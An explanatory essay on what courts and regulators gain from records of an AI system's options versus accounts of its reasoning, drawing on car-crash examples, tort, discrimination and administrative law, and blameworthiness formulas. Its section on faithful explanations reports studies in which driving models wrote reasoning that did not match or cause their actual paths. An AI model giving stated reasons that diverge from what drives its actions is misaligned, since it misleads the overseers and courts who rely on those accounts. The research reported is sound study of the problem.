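# Explaining an AI system's options and choices versus explaining its reasoning: what each gives a court or regulator

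## What is the difference between explaining a system's options and explaining its reasoning?

Courts and regulators ask for explanations when a decision has caused harm, or might. If a doctor misdiagnoses a patient, a court will want to know which facts she considered, which she ignored, and how she reached the diagnosis. Software now makes or shapes many such decisions, including grading loan applications, reading medical scans and steering cars. Someone who challenges one of these decisions can ask for two kinds of explanation. An *options explanation* describes which alternatives the system had or considered, how it ranked them (if it did), and which it chose. A *reasoning explanation* describes the information and intermediate steps that caused the system to choose as it did.

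The distinction comes from a remark about what regulators want. In *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) wrote that, ideally, an AI system or the people who built it could say which options the system had in a particular case and how it chose among them. They doubted that anyone could explain this through a story, as lawyers expect. They call such a story an "Asimov explanation", after Isaac Asimov's robot tales, in which people make sense of a robot by following its logic as they would a person's.

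Reed and colleagues don't distinguish between the two requests, and treat the options and choices as roughly what the story would contain. But their own worked example shows that you can have much of one without the other.

### A collision, line by line

Reed and colleagues imagine a fully autonomous car that hits a pedestrian who has stepped into the road, a case based loosely on the crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018. The car has lidar, which measures distance with lasers and detects an object's outline, and sonar, which adds information about the object's three-dimensional shape. Reed and colleagues then write out what an explanation might look like if analysts had good tools for studying the system. The table shows each line of that explanation and the kind of information it gives.

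| Line in the car's explanation | Kind |
|---|---|
| Speed, light conditions and other sensor data | Neither: these are the circumstances |
| There is something in the road, most likely a black plastic bag (probability 0.82) | Options: the top-ranked label |
| The car does not slow down | Choice |
| It does not slow down *because* of the bag label | Reasoning |
| Lidar signals finish processing before sonar signals, so the system works from outline first | Reasoning |
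| With more data, the object is probably a person (0.91) | Options: a new top-ranked label |
| The car brakes, too late to stop | Choice |
| The system recalculates the label as lidar and sonar data arrive | Reasoning |
| Sonar counts for more than lidar in the decision to brake: 0.6 × p(sonar) + 0.4 × p(lidar) | Reasoning |
| On lidar data, "person" overtook "bag" at about the moment the sonar data came in, still unprocessed | Reasoning, inferred from a model of the system |
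| Braking starts 0.27 seconds later | Choice: its timing |

Without the reasoning lines, a court still knows what the car did and when: it labeled the object a bag and didn't brake, then labeled it a person, braked, and collided. But the court doesn't know why the first label was wrong. If it has only the reasoning lines, it knows that the system gives sonar more weight than lidar and that sonar data arrives late, but not how close the decision was.

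The options lines still contain little information about what the car could have done. "Bag" and "person" are labels for an object, not actions. The only actions listed are carrying on and braking, so a judge couldn't tell from the list whether the car could have steered around the object, or eased off the accelerator while there was still an 18% chance that it wasn't a bag.

If the 0.91 came from the weighting formula (Reed and colleagues don't say that it did), lidar must have contributed at least 0.31, because sonar can contribute at most 0.6. That requires a lidar probability for "person" of at least 0.775. Lidar would then have switched from bag to person on its own, which fits the line about its overtaking. The example doesn't show whether the slow sonar caused the late braking or the car would have braked at the same moment without it. Anyone arguing that the manufacturer had built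 the sensor processing badly would need to establish this.

The human driver's version is much shorter. She was under the speed limit and keeping a good lookout because the light was poor. She saw the pedestrian, but his dark coat was flapping and she took him for a rubbish bag, so she didn't slow down. Any other driver would have made the same mistake. She braked hard when she realised, but it was too late.

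The driver's account gives her choices and reasons but no options. She doesn't mention swerving, and presumably nobody minds, because everyone in the courtroom already knows what a driver can do. Reed and colleagues observe that the main elements of the two accounts match, and that the car's is more reliable because it includes data and is explicit about its uncertainty. Hers sounds definite but relies on memory, which people tend to revise in their own favour. The car's account lacks a coherent thread of "motives" or "intentions". An analyst could connect the pieces into a story with such a thread, but the thread would be the analyst's interpretation.

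### Where the 0.82 comes from

The car's object recogniser is a learned model, that is, a large mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers called weights. Sensor readings go in as a list of numbers. Each layer of the function multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, and the last layer produces a score *s* for every label the model has. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

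$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If "bag" and "person" were the only labels, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 would come out as 0.82 and 0.18. (This makes 0.82 a score in the form of a probability. Whether 82% of such objects really are bags is something the developers have to check separately.)

A training program sets the model's weights. It runs the model on labelled examples, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. No engineer writes a rule that flapping dark outlines are bags. One might extract rules from the finished model, but Reed and colleagues expect these to be about the colour values of individual pixels, which would mean nothing to a judge. They note that older rule-based systems are only a partial exception, since machine learning now generates most of the rule sets too.

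A classifier like this one already scores every label, so ranking the labels takes almost no extra work. But its reasons are spread across all its weights, and someone has to extract them.

### What counts as an option

The question "Could the car have stopped?" has at least three readings, depending on the kind of option meant. An *available* option is something the system could have output or done in the situation, whether or not it processed that possibility. A *represented* option is one that the system's internal state carries information about. A *considered* option is one the system evaluated in a way that could have affected its choice.

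A recent experiment separates a system's options from its reasoning. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a sentence of reasoning, and then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. When they put stationary obstacles in the car's lane in a simulator, 58.1% of the paths the model generated ran into the space the obstacle occupied.

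The model could already produce braking paths. Without changing any of its weights, the researchers added a term to the path generation that pushes the path away from an obstacle whose exact position they supplied. Intrusions fell to 14.5%. In a separate set of 24 replayed scenes where only braking would avoid a stopped car, contacts fell from 13 to none.

The model also represented the option of stopping, though some of the evidence is indirect. A probe (a small model trained to read one piece of information from another model's internal state) distinguished scenes with an obstacle from empty road almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Strictly, this shows only that the model had information about the obstacle. Its written reasoning is better evidence that it represented stopping. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from lengthwise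 in the lane to sideways across it, the share of written traces calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%.

The model barely considered the obstacle. The same turn of the vehicle changed the planned distance by 0.41 metres, and because it also changed the camera image, Cercola and colleagues treat this result as supporting evidence only. The plan depended mostly on how fast the car had been going. In tests on real driving clips, removing the motion history shifted the path along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The obstacle did have some effect, since the model slowed by about 2 metres per second in the 24 scenes, but this was not enough. Consideration seems to come in degrees, and a system can consider an obstacle too little for it to matter.

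If a manufacturer told a court that stopping was "among the system's options", the statement would therefore be true of Alpamayo-1.5 but badly misleading. A court or regulator that demands a system's options has to specify which sense of "options" it means. This ambiguity hardly arises with some older designs. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) works with rule-based planners whose execution record contains the active constraints, candidate paths, safety checks, components of each score and final choice. The options such a planner considered are the candidate paths in that record.

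### Cause, justification and motive

The word "why" is about as ambiguous as the word "option", because it can refer to what justifies an action, what motivates it or what explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour and may justify it. If ministers introduced it because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, that is their motive. What explains an action can differ from both. Othello's motive for killing Desdemona is her infidelity, as he takes it to be. She was not unfaithful, so his belief that she was explains the killing, and nothing justifies it.

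A reasoning explanation describes what caused a decision. A justification is an argument that the decision was right under the applicable standard, whatever caused it, which is why Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the two. The human driver included a justification in her account when she said that anyone would have mistaken the coat for a bag, which could be true even if she had been looking at her phone.

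Companies do this too. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo later reported minor injuries, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). Waymo said in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026) that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It then compared this with its model of a fully attentive human driver. Waymo thus described a detection, a choice and a justification. The justification may well be good, but an investigator who wanted to know why the car was going 17 mph past double-parked vehicles outside a school, or whether its planner had evaluated going slower, would need more information from Waymo.

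Motive is the exception, because nothing in the car is clearly a motive. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who divides "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, for no purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll. Why the car braked late is a "how come?" question. The "what for?" questions are for people, because somebody decided that the car should act on an outline before the shape data were ready, and that person could have had good or bad motives.

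Regulators tend to blur these distinctions. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, describes the main aim of explaining an AI decision as justifying the result to the person affected, and defines a "rationale explanation" as the reasons that led to the outcome. The justification may differ from those reasons. For example, a bank might justify refusing a loan by pointing to the applicant's low income when the model's score had depended mainly on their postcode.

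### Why this and not that

One kind of question requires both an alternative and a reason. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", where "that" is a *foil*, something that didn't happen. To answer one, you look for a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. In his example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this if Oxford didn't also invite him. His wish to be among good friends was also a cause of the trip, but he had good friends at Oxford too, so it doesn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

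The right answer depends on the foil, the alternative used for comparison. Lipton takes an example from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why India has one rather than other countries.

In a collision case too, the explanation can depend on the foil, which is the alternative we compare with what happened. If we ask why the car braked late rather than early, the explanation is that the object's outline looked like a bag and the shape data came late. If we ask why this car hit the man when a careful driver would have missed him, the dark coat doesn't explain the difference, because the careful driver would have faced it too. The slow sonar might explain it. Nothing on Reed and colleagues' list explains why the car braked rather than steered.

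An options explanation supplies candidates for the foil, the alternative against which the outcome is compared, and a reasoning explanation supplies the difference between the foil and what happened. The foil doesn't have to come from the system's own list. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on automated planning, it is the alternative that the person asking has in mind. A lawyer can therefore ask "why not swerve?" about a planner that never generated a swerve. The correct answer would be that swerving was not among the candidates, which could be more damaging than any reason for rejecting it.

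Contrastive questions are also easier to answer, because the answer only has to give the difference between the two outcomes. Miller imagines a program that classifies insects and spiders. To explain why it labelled an image "spider" and not "beetle", one need only mention the eight legs, and can leave out the eyes and wings. This is convenient for a court but also risky, because real cases usually contain several differences at once, and Lipton concedes that his account doesn't yet settle what to do about them. Not everyone accepts that explanation works this way. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some plain why-questions have no implied alternative and call for an unbroken causal chain, as an accident investigator's questions often do. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions Ruben's view that traditional theories can handle contrasts well. These objections don't change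 the practical point that someone who asks "why not brake earlier?" needs to be told about braking earlier.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can address the right contrast and still be false. A *faithful* explanation correctly describes what caused the output, while a merely plausible one sounds as if it does. A separate step or method produces a *post hoc* explanation after the decision. Post hoc explanations can be faithful, but the ones people give all the time are not very accurate.

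Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, proposed a test for explanations. It treats an explanation as a simple rule and checks whether the rule's predictions match the AI system's when the input changes a little. If a bank explains that low income led it to reject an application, raising the income should change the system's answer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues were far more hopeful than Reed and colleagues were four years later, mainly because they required less of an explanation. On their reading, the law mostly requires an explanation to show whether and how certain factors affected an outcome, and one can often find that out by varying the inputs, without examining the system's internal workings. Reed and colleagues wanted an account of how the decision came about, so both groups may be right.

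Driving models now routinely write accounts of their reasoning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. When Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended up on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. For another model, AutoVLA, the path matched in 187 of 202.

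AutoVLA's reasoning text matched the car's path, but its content did little to steer the car, perhaps because both the text and the path came from the same images. When the researchers rewrote what the reasoning said, the path moved on average by 0.2 metres or less beyond the effect of a harmless paraphrase. Deleting the text moved the path by 0.45 metres, and blanking the cameras moved it by about 2.4 metres. Agreement between a stated reason and an action is therefore weak evidence that the reason caused the action. Skill at answering causal questions doesn't help much either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation across models between how accurately they answered questions about what was influencing a car's behaviour and how accurately they planned its path.

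*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* takes the stated reasons from the same program state that produced the planner's motion, so they are guaranteed to reflect how the planner chose that motion. A network that learns to imitate the planner's reasons and paths doesn't automatically have this guarantee.

### Before deployment and after harm

After a collision, there is one set of inputs and one course of events to explain, and usually an obvious alternative to compare them with. Reed and colleagues think an explanation is often possible at this stage, even for machine-learning systems, though perhaps only a few experts could follow it.

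A regulator deciding whether to allow a self-driving car on the road has no single event to ask about. A rule-based system may contain millions of paths from input to decision, small changes in input can lead to very different results, and there may be no single explanation that covers them all. Developers can prepare the car for foreseeable situations, such as by training it on moose and bears if it will be used in Canada, but no one knows how it would react to something unexpected, like a peacock on an English country lane. Advance approval therefore tends to rely on performance figures rather than explanations.

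Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that explanation after harm depends on what the system stored. People generally remember enough about a decision to say something about it later, but software keeps only what its designers set it up to keep. A court could see the 0.82, the 0.91 and the 0.27 seconds only if somebody had decided, long before the collision, that the car should log them or enough data to recompute them. If the car discards its rejected paths, an analyst may still be able to rerun the planner on the stored inputs, but not if the car discards those inputs too.

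## What could a record of options and choices prove about a decision?

If the car in the collision example had logged the paths it rejected, a court would want that log, because many legal tests depend on whether somebody could have done better. A bad outcome seldom settles this on its own. As Reed and colleagues point out, a doctor can meet every standard of her profession and still misdiagnose a patient. They describe the law's "what" and "why" questions as normative questions in disguise, since a court asks what happened in order to compare it with what ought to have happened.

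Some comparative tests require only that a better alternative was available, while others require that someone considered it or at least knew about it. All the tests below concern the alternatives open to a person or an organisation, so a machine's list of options is evidence about what that person or organisation could have done.

### Negligence

A defendant is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and this causes harm. The best-known American test for the first part, breach of duty, comes from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, ran into a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard he could have called for help, and nearby tugs could have pumped the barge out. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability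 of an accident without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). Failing to take the precaution is a breach if

$$B < P \times L$$

Hand didn't put figures on any of these. He held only that the barge company should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had an excuse for being away. For that ruling, the option only had to be available, whether or not the company had ever considered it.

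A planner's log could give a court some of the figures that Hand lacked. If it shows a braking path with a low collision risk and a short delay, a claimant has some evidence of both *P* and *B*. But the log may include a path that the tyres couldn't follow on ice, or omit one that the car could have taken.

The log also doesn't establish whether the car should be compared with a careful human driver or a good automated one. Reed and colleagues discuss a 2016 Tesla crash in which the driving system apparently mistook another vehicle for part of the sky. No human driver ought to make that mistake. Yet until then, by their account, Teslas driving themselves had crashed far less often than human drivers would have. A record showing that the car could have braked with little downside would settle the case under the human standard, but perhaps not under the automated one. Reed and colleagues think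 the courts could work out a standard over several hundred crash cases, but the earliest cases would have to be decided without it.

### A safer design

Someone injured by a product in the United States can often sue the maker without proving negligence. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, contains the main modern statement of the test for a defective design. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Henderson and Twerski, who helped write this test, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*. In most design cases, the claimant has to show that such an alternative "was available".

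It is again enough to show that an alternative was available, provided it was a sensible one. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an injured person can recover damages for a poor design without the court considering how the maker chose it. New Jersey courts instruct juries that even if the state of the art permitted another design, they must still decide whether that design was reasonable in the circumstances and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it.

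Evidence that a maker never looked for safer designs can still hurt its case. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer’s Design Process* describes a case against the machinery maker Ingersoll-Rand. A manager testified about safety features that competitors already used, and said the company had tested no additional ones because doing so would have been a "complete waste of time". The court found that the company hadn't done enough to reduce the risks. The competitors' machines were already evidence that safer designs were possible, but the testimony probably also counted against the company.

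Courts are only beginning to apply this law to AI. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let a case go ahead against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that the company agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving open larger questions, including how to apply the alternative-design test to software that adapts. According to a National Law Review article, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service rather than a product in the consolidated suits over it. The article also suggests that the usual analysis may not fit generative AI, because no particular piece of programming produces a particular output.

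This last objection seems weak. An alternative design is a different system, and one can compare two systems by running both on the same inputs, without knowing why either produced its outputs. Cercola and colleagues did roughly this when they ran Alpamayo-1.5 with and without their obstacle-avoiding term. They showed that the modified model did better without having to explain the original's reasoning. A claimant would still need more evidence, because a real car would have to locate the obstacle with its own sensors.

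### A less discriminatory practice

Under disparate-impact law, a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act applies this to employment in three steps. The claimant must first show that a practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative practice that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity but that the employer refuses to adopt.

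The word "refuses" seems to require more than an available alternative, since an employer can hardly refuse one it doesn't know about. An employer whose developers tried forty versions of a hiring model and kept the results has a record of which less discriminatory versions it knew about. That record could be good evidence for a claimant, but a badly advised employer might skip the comparison to avoid creating it.

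The record that matters here covers the models a company could have used, whereas a hiring system itself chooses between options like "interview" and "reject". *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a company that wants software to find good employees and has to define "good". It could define good employees as those who are rarely late. But if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, and poorer people live further from work and are late more often, this definition disadvantages people with an immigrant background even if they are better employees in other ways. Defining "good" by sales might be a less discriminatory alternative, but that option would never appear in a log of what the system did with one applicant.

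The US federal government has been withdrawing from this area of law. Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and had included the test since 1977. The change took effect on 21 July 2026. The Bureau reasoned that discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic doesn't refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will agree, and American Banker's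 *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* expects lawsuits that could last for years.

The test still applies under other laws. Title VII's version is in a statute, which an executive order can't repeal, and KPMG notes that the Bureau's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act or state disparate-impact laws. American Banker names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. So a record of rejected, less discriminatory models could still help a job applicant or a state regulator. But a borrower suing under the federal credit statute would first have to persuade a court that the Bureau has misread that statute.

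### Federal agencies

Whether a decision-maker considered alternatives matters most in US administrative law. A court can strike down an agency's policy change as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important alternative.

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal road-safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. When carmakers planned to install automatic belts that people could detach, the agency concluded that these might not save many lives and dropped the whole requirement. The Supreme Court held that the agency should first have considered requiring airbags. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the department had ended a programme for people brought to the country as children, which protected them from deportation and made them eligible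 for work permits and other benefits. The department's legal objection was mainly to the benefits, and the Court held that it should have considered ending those while keeping the protection from deportation.

In both cases the alternative was obviously available, and the agencies lost because they hadn't considered it when they decided. In *Regents* the Court also declined to rely on fuller reasons that the department gave nine months after its decision, so a record made at the time is worth far more than a reconstruction. The record doesn't have to show that the agency chose the best option. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, courts usually defer to agencies once a policy is in place, and ask only that a particular decision not be arbitrary or random.

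If an agency used an AI system to generate and reject alternatives, the log would show that the system had evaluated them. This may not count as consideration by the agency, and I expect a court would want some sign that an official had read the log.

### Choosing between military targets

Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is a rule almost purely about options. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage, it must select the one whose attack "may be expected to cause the least danger" to civilians and civilian objects. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) gives the example of an army that could cut the enemy's communications by bombing a telephone exchange or by hitting transmission lines far from any town. If both attacks offer a similar advantage, the army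 must hit the lines.

The United States isn't a party to the Protocol, and the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, first published in 2015, denied that customary law binds countries outside the Protocol to this rule. Just Security's *The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection* argues against that position with a hypothetical. An army can stop a weapons shipment by destroying either Road A, which runs through a city, or Road B, which runs through empty countryside. Destroying Road A would kill at least ten civilians, and destroying Road B would kill none. Under the manual, the army may choose Road A as long as those deaths are not excessive for the advantage gained. The same manual requires commanders to choose the less harmful weapon when two would work equally well, which makes its position on targets hard to defend.

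For countries bound by the rule, the test in the text is whether a choice was "possible", so a commander who never thought of Road B isn't obviously excused. But the relevant danger is what one could expect beforehand, and a road that nobody could have known about presumably doesn't count. The standard seems to cover roughly the options a diligent planner would have found.

Software increasingly helps find the options. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that decision-support systems change what commanders can foresee and compare, while the legal rules stay the same. A model of a power grid might estimate how long a strike on a substation would disrupt water supplies and hospitals, which a commander could once only guess at. But a system might also leave out the informal routes that aid convoys use, because databases often lack them. The commander would then overlook a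 serious harm without having decided it was acceptable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the humans using such a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. A log that lists only Road A therefore doesn't clear the commander, who may have had other ways to find Road B.

### Putting a number on the better alternative

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a formula for this kind of comparison. The formula isn't a legal test, but anyone who uses it has to state each quantity.

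Let *a* be the action taken, *a′* an alternative and *φ* the harm, and write $P_a(\varphi)$ for the probability that doing *a* results in *φ*. The first step is to find how much the alternative would have lowered that probability, counting any increase as zero:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\big(0,\ P_a(\varphi) - P_{a'}(\varphi)\big)$$

The second step discounts this by the alternative's extra cost, where *c* is the expected cost of an action:

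$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \times \frac{N - \max\big(c(a') - c(a),\ 0\big)}{N}$$

*N* must be larger than the cost of any action on the list, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. The degree of blameworthiness for the harm is the highest value that any alternative gives.

The discount is for cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. Setting *N* close to the cost of Bob's life brings the result close to zero.

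Suppose a car is approaching an unidentified object. Continuing carries a 0.09 chance of injuring someone. Braking carries a 0.02 chance but adds a combined 1 unit of delay, discomfort and risk of being hit from behind. If *N* is 10, the discount is 9/10. Braking would have lowered the probability of injury by 0.07, so the car's degree of blameworthiness is 0.07 × 0.9 = 0.063. The table changes one thing at a time.

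| Change to the case | Calculation | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 × 0.9 | 0.063 |
| *N* is 2, so cost matters more | 0.07 × 0.5 | 0.035 |
| *N* is 100, so cost hardly matters | 0.07 × 0.99 | 0.069 |
| The list also has swerving: 0.01 chance of injury, extra cost 4 | 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048, less than braking | 0.063 |
| The same swerve, but with an extra cost of 1 | 0.08 × 0.9 | 0.072 |
| The list has no alternative to continuing | No comparison | 0 |
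| The car's own estimate for continuing, 0.03, replaces 0.09 | 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.009 |

Unlike Hand's test, the formula leaves out the size of the harm. The result is 0.063 whether the injury is a bruise or a death, unless somebody picks a larger *N* for the death. Under Hand's test, if braking would lower the probability of injury by 0.07 at a cost of 1, failing to brake is a breach when the harm is greater than 1/0.07, or about 14.3 units.

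It also ties blame to a particular harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can pull a lever. If he doesn't, six people die. If he does, five of them die anyway and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. If he leaves the lever alone, he isn't blameworthy for the five deaths, but he is for the sixth, to a degree of 0.8 if pulling the lever has no drawbacks. Likewise, a claimant needs the record to show an alternative that would have made their own injury less likely, not just one in which the car would have used less fuel.

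### Who writes the list

The degree of blameworthiness depends heavily on which options are listed. With *N* fixed, adding an alternative can raise the degree or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, so a manufacturer benefits from a short list and a claimant from a long one. Even an option that nobody thinks the car should have taken can raise the degree. Adding "drive into the wall" at a cost of 15 requires *N* to exceed 15, and at *N* = 20 the degree of blameworthiness in the original case rises from 0.063 to 0.0665.

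Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the modeller helps decide what counts as a cost. Which options the modeller lists can matter just as much. In their example of a man who acts with a gun to his head, whether he acted intentionally under their definitions depends on whether the modeller includes "refuse and die" among his options.

Whoever designs the record also chooses how much each option covers. Quéguiner discusses an operation to stop an army by destroying every bridge over a river. Destroying one bridge may look disproportionate to the pilot who does it, because the enemy can use the others, but the operation as a whole may be lawful. For a car, the record could cover the last half-second before impact, when hard braking might be the only alternative left, or the previous ten seconds, when the car could have slowed gently. If the manufacturer logs only the last half-second,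 it is much harder to establish what the car could have done earlier.

Courts can limit the list of options themselves. In *State Farm* the Supreme Court didn't expect the agency to consider every conceivable device, but the agency did have to consider airbags because the existing rule already provided for them. A court could similarly start with the manoeuvres that a maker advertised, tested or taught the car, then let either side argue for adding others.

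An option missing from the system's list may be evidence of a design fault. If a car's planner never generates swerving as an option, an expert might show in a simulator that the car could have swerved safely, and the claim would then be about the planner's design. The omission doesn't prove a fault, since the designers may have excluded swerving because it causes more crashes than it prevents. How to obtain such a list depends on the type of system, and some systems have no ready-made list.

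### Whose probabilities

The last row of the table is the most worrying for a court that relies on logs. The car misread the scene, so its own estimate is too low and makes its choice look seven times less blameworthy. Choices judged by a system's own figures will look more reasonable the worse the system is at recognising danger.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by letting the user of their formula choose whichever probabilities seem appropriate, rather than requiring the agent's own. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is unlikely to hit anyone. A doctor may believe a drug is safe for a patient because he was too lazy to read its warning. In the doctor's case, they would use the probabilities he *should* have had. For a car, these might be the estimates a competently built system would have made from the same sensor data. Working them out takes other evidence, such as test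 results or a rerun with a better recogniser. Using hindsight would be unfairly harsh, because after the collision the probability that the object was a person is 1.

The ranking can also mislead, because it depends on what the system measures. Reed and colleagues give the example of a disaster-response robot that takes a longer route to avoid a weakened building. This route ranks below the direct one if the robot measures time or fuel, but above it if the robot measures the chance of finishing the mission. If a robot that ranks routes by time goes through the building, its log will show that it chose its best option.

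### The developer's choice and the system's choice

The record of a single decision can also direct attention to the wrong decision. When the car carried on towards the "bag", it may have chosen well given its estimates and its instructions. Months or years earlier, somebody had decided that it should keep its speed when the top label was a bag at 0.82. The alternatives to that earlier decision included slowing down whenever the chance of a person exceeded some threshold. If those alternatives were recorded, they are in design documents and test results, not in the car's log.

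The people who know what the options were may not work for the organisation that used the system. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that organisations often deploy AI systems after others have made many of the important choices, and that the effects of those choices may appear only when the system is in use. A hospital or bank can honestly report that it had two options, to follow the system's recommendation or to override it, even if its supplier had hundreds of options.

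When several parties cause a harm together, each may also bear little blame for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. If each justifiably expects the others to overfish, restraint by any one of them would hardly have changed the outcome, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness. The group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1 if it is treated as a single agent that could have acted differently. Similarly, if a sensor supplier and a carmaker each left a fault that was enough to cause a collision, each could show that fixing its own fault would not have prevented the collision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest ways to divide the group's blame among its members but leave the matter to further research.

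Braking once for an object that might be a person has almost no drawback, but a rule of braking for every such object causes needless stops across all the cars that follow it, and some of those stops will cause rear-end collisions. A court that looks only at the one journey will therefore underestimate the drawbacks of the safer design. The manufacturer's evidence of them would be data from the whole fleet on how often the cars met such objects and what happened when they braked.

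## What could an account of the reasoning prove that a record of options cannot?

In a hypothetical case, two lenders refuse the same applicant the same loan. Each uses a model to score how likely applicants are to repay. Both lenders approve scores of 0.70 or more, send scores between 0.65 and 0.70 to a loan officer, and refuse the rest. She scores 0.62 on both models, so both logs record the same three options, score and refusal.

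Both models start at 0.80 and subtract. The debt model takes off 0.01 for every $1,000 an applicant owes, and she owes $18,000. The postcode model ignores debts and takes off 0.18 for anyone who lives in certain postcodes, where most people belong to one ethnic minority. Neither model has ethnicity as an input. (Real credit models use far more inputs, and the effects rarely add up this neatly.)

A court with only the logs would have to treat the two refusals alike. But the applicant may have a discrimination claim against only one of the lenders, because some legal tests depend on why someone made a decision, not on what else they could have decided.

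### Discrimination and pretext

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Claimants rarely have a confession, so courts usually work by elimination, following steps the Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who then took part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. The company later advertised for mechanics and turned him down. Once Green had shown that he was qualified and that the company had kept looking, it had to give a lawful reason, and it pointed to the protest. Green could then argue that this reason was a pretext, for example by showing that the company had rehired white workers who had done something about as serious.

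Documents written when a decision was made can be the best evidence of the reasons for it. In a 1987 murder trial, Georgia prosecutors removed all the remaining Black prospective jurors and gave neutral-sounding reasons. It was known from the trial which jurors they could have removed and which they did, but their notes came out only nearly twenty years later, with the Black prospective jurors' names highlighted in green. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court found that race had motivated at least two of the removals.

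Suppose the lender with the postcode model tells the applicant that it refused her because of her debts. A faithful account of the model's reasoning would prove this false. If a human loan officer had made the decision and given a false reason, jurors could treat it as powerful evidence of discrimination, since people are supposed to know their own reasons. A false reason is probably weaker evidence when a model made the decision, because the lender's spokesperson may have guessed wrong about the model. Several US appeals courts reject a claim of pretext if the employer honestly believed the reason it gave, and a lender could make the same argument.

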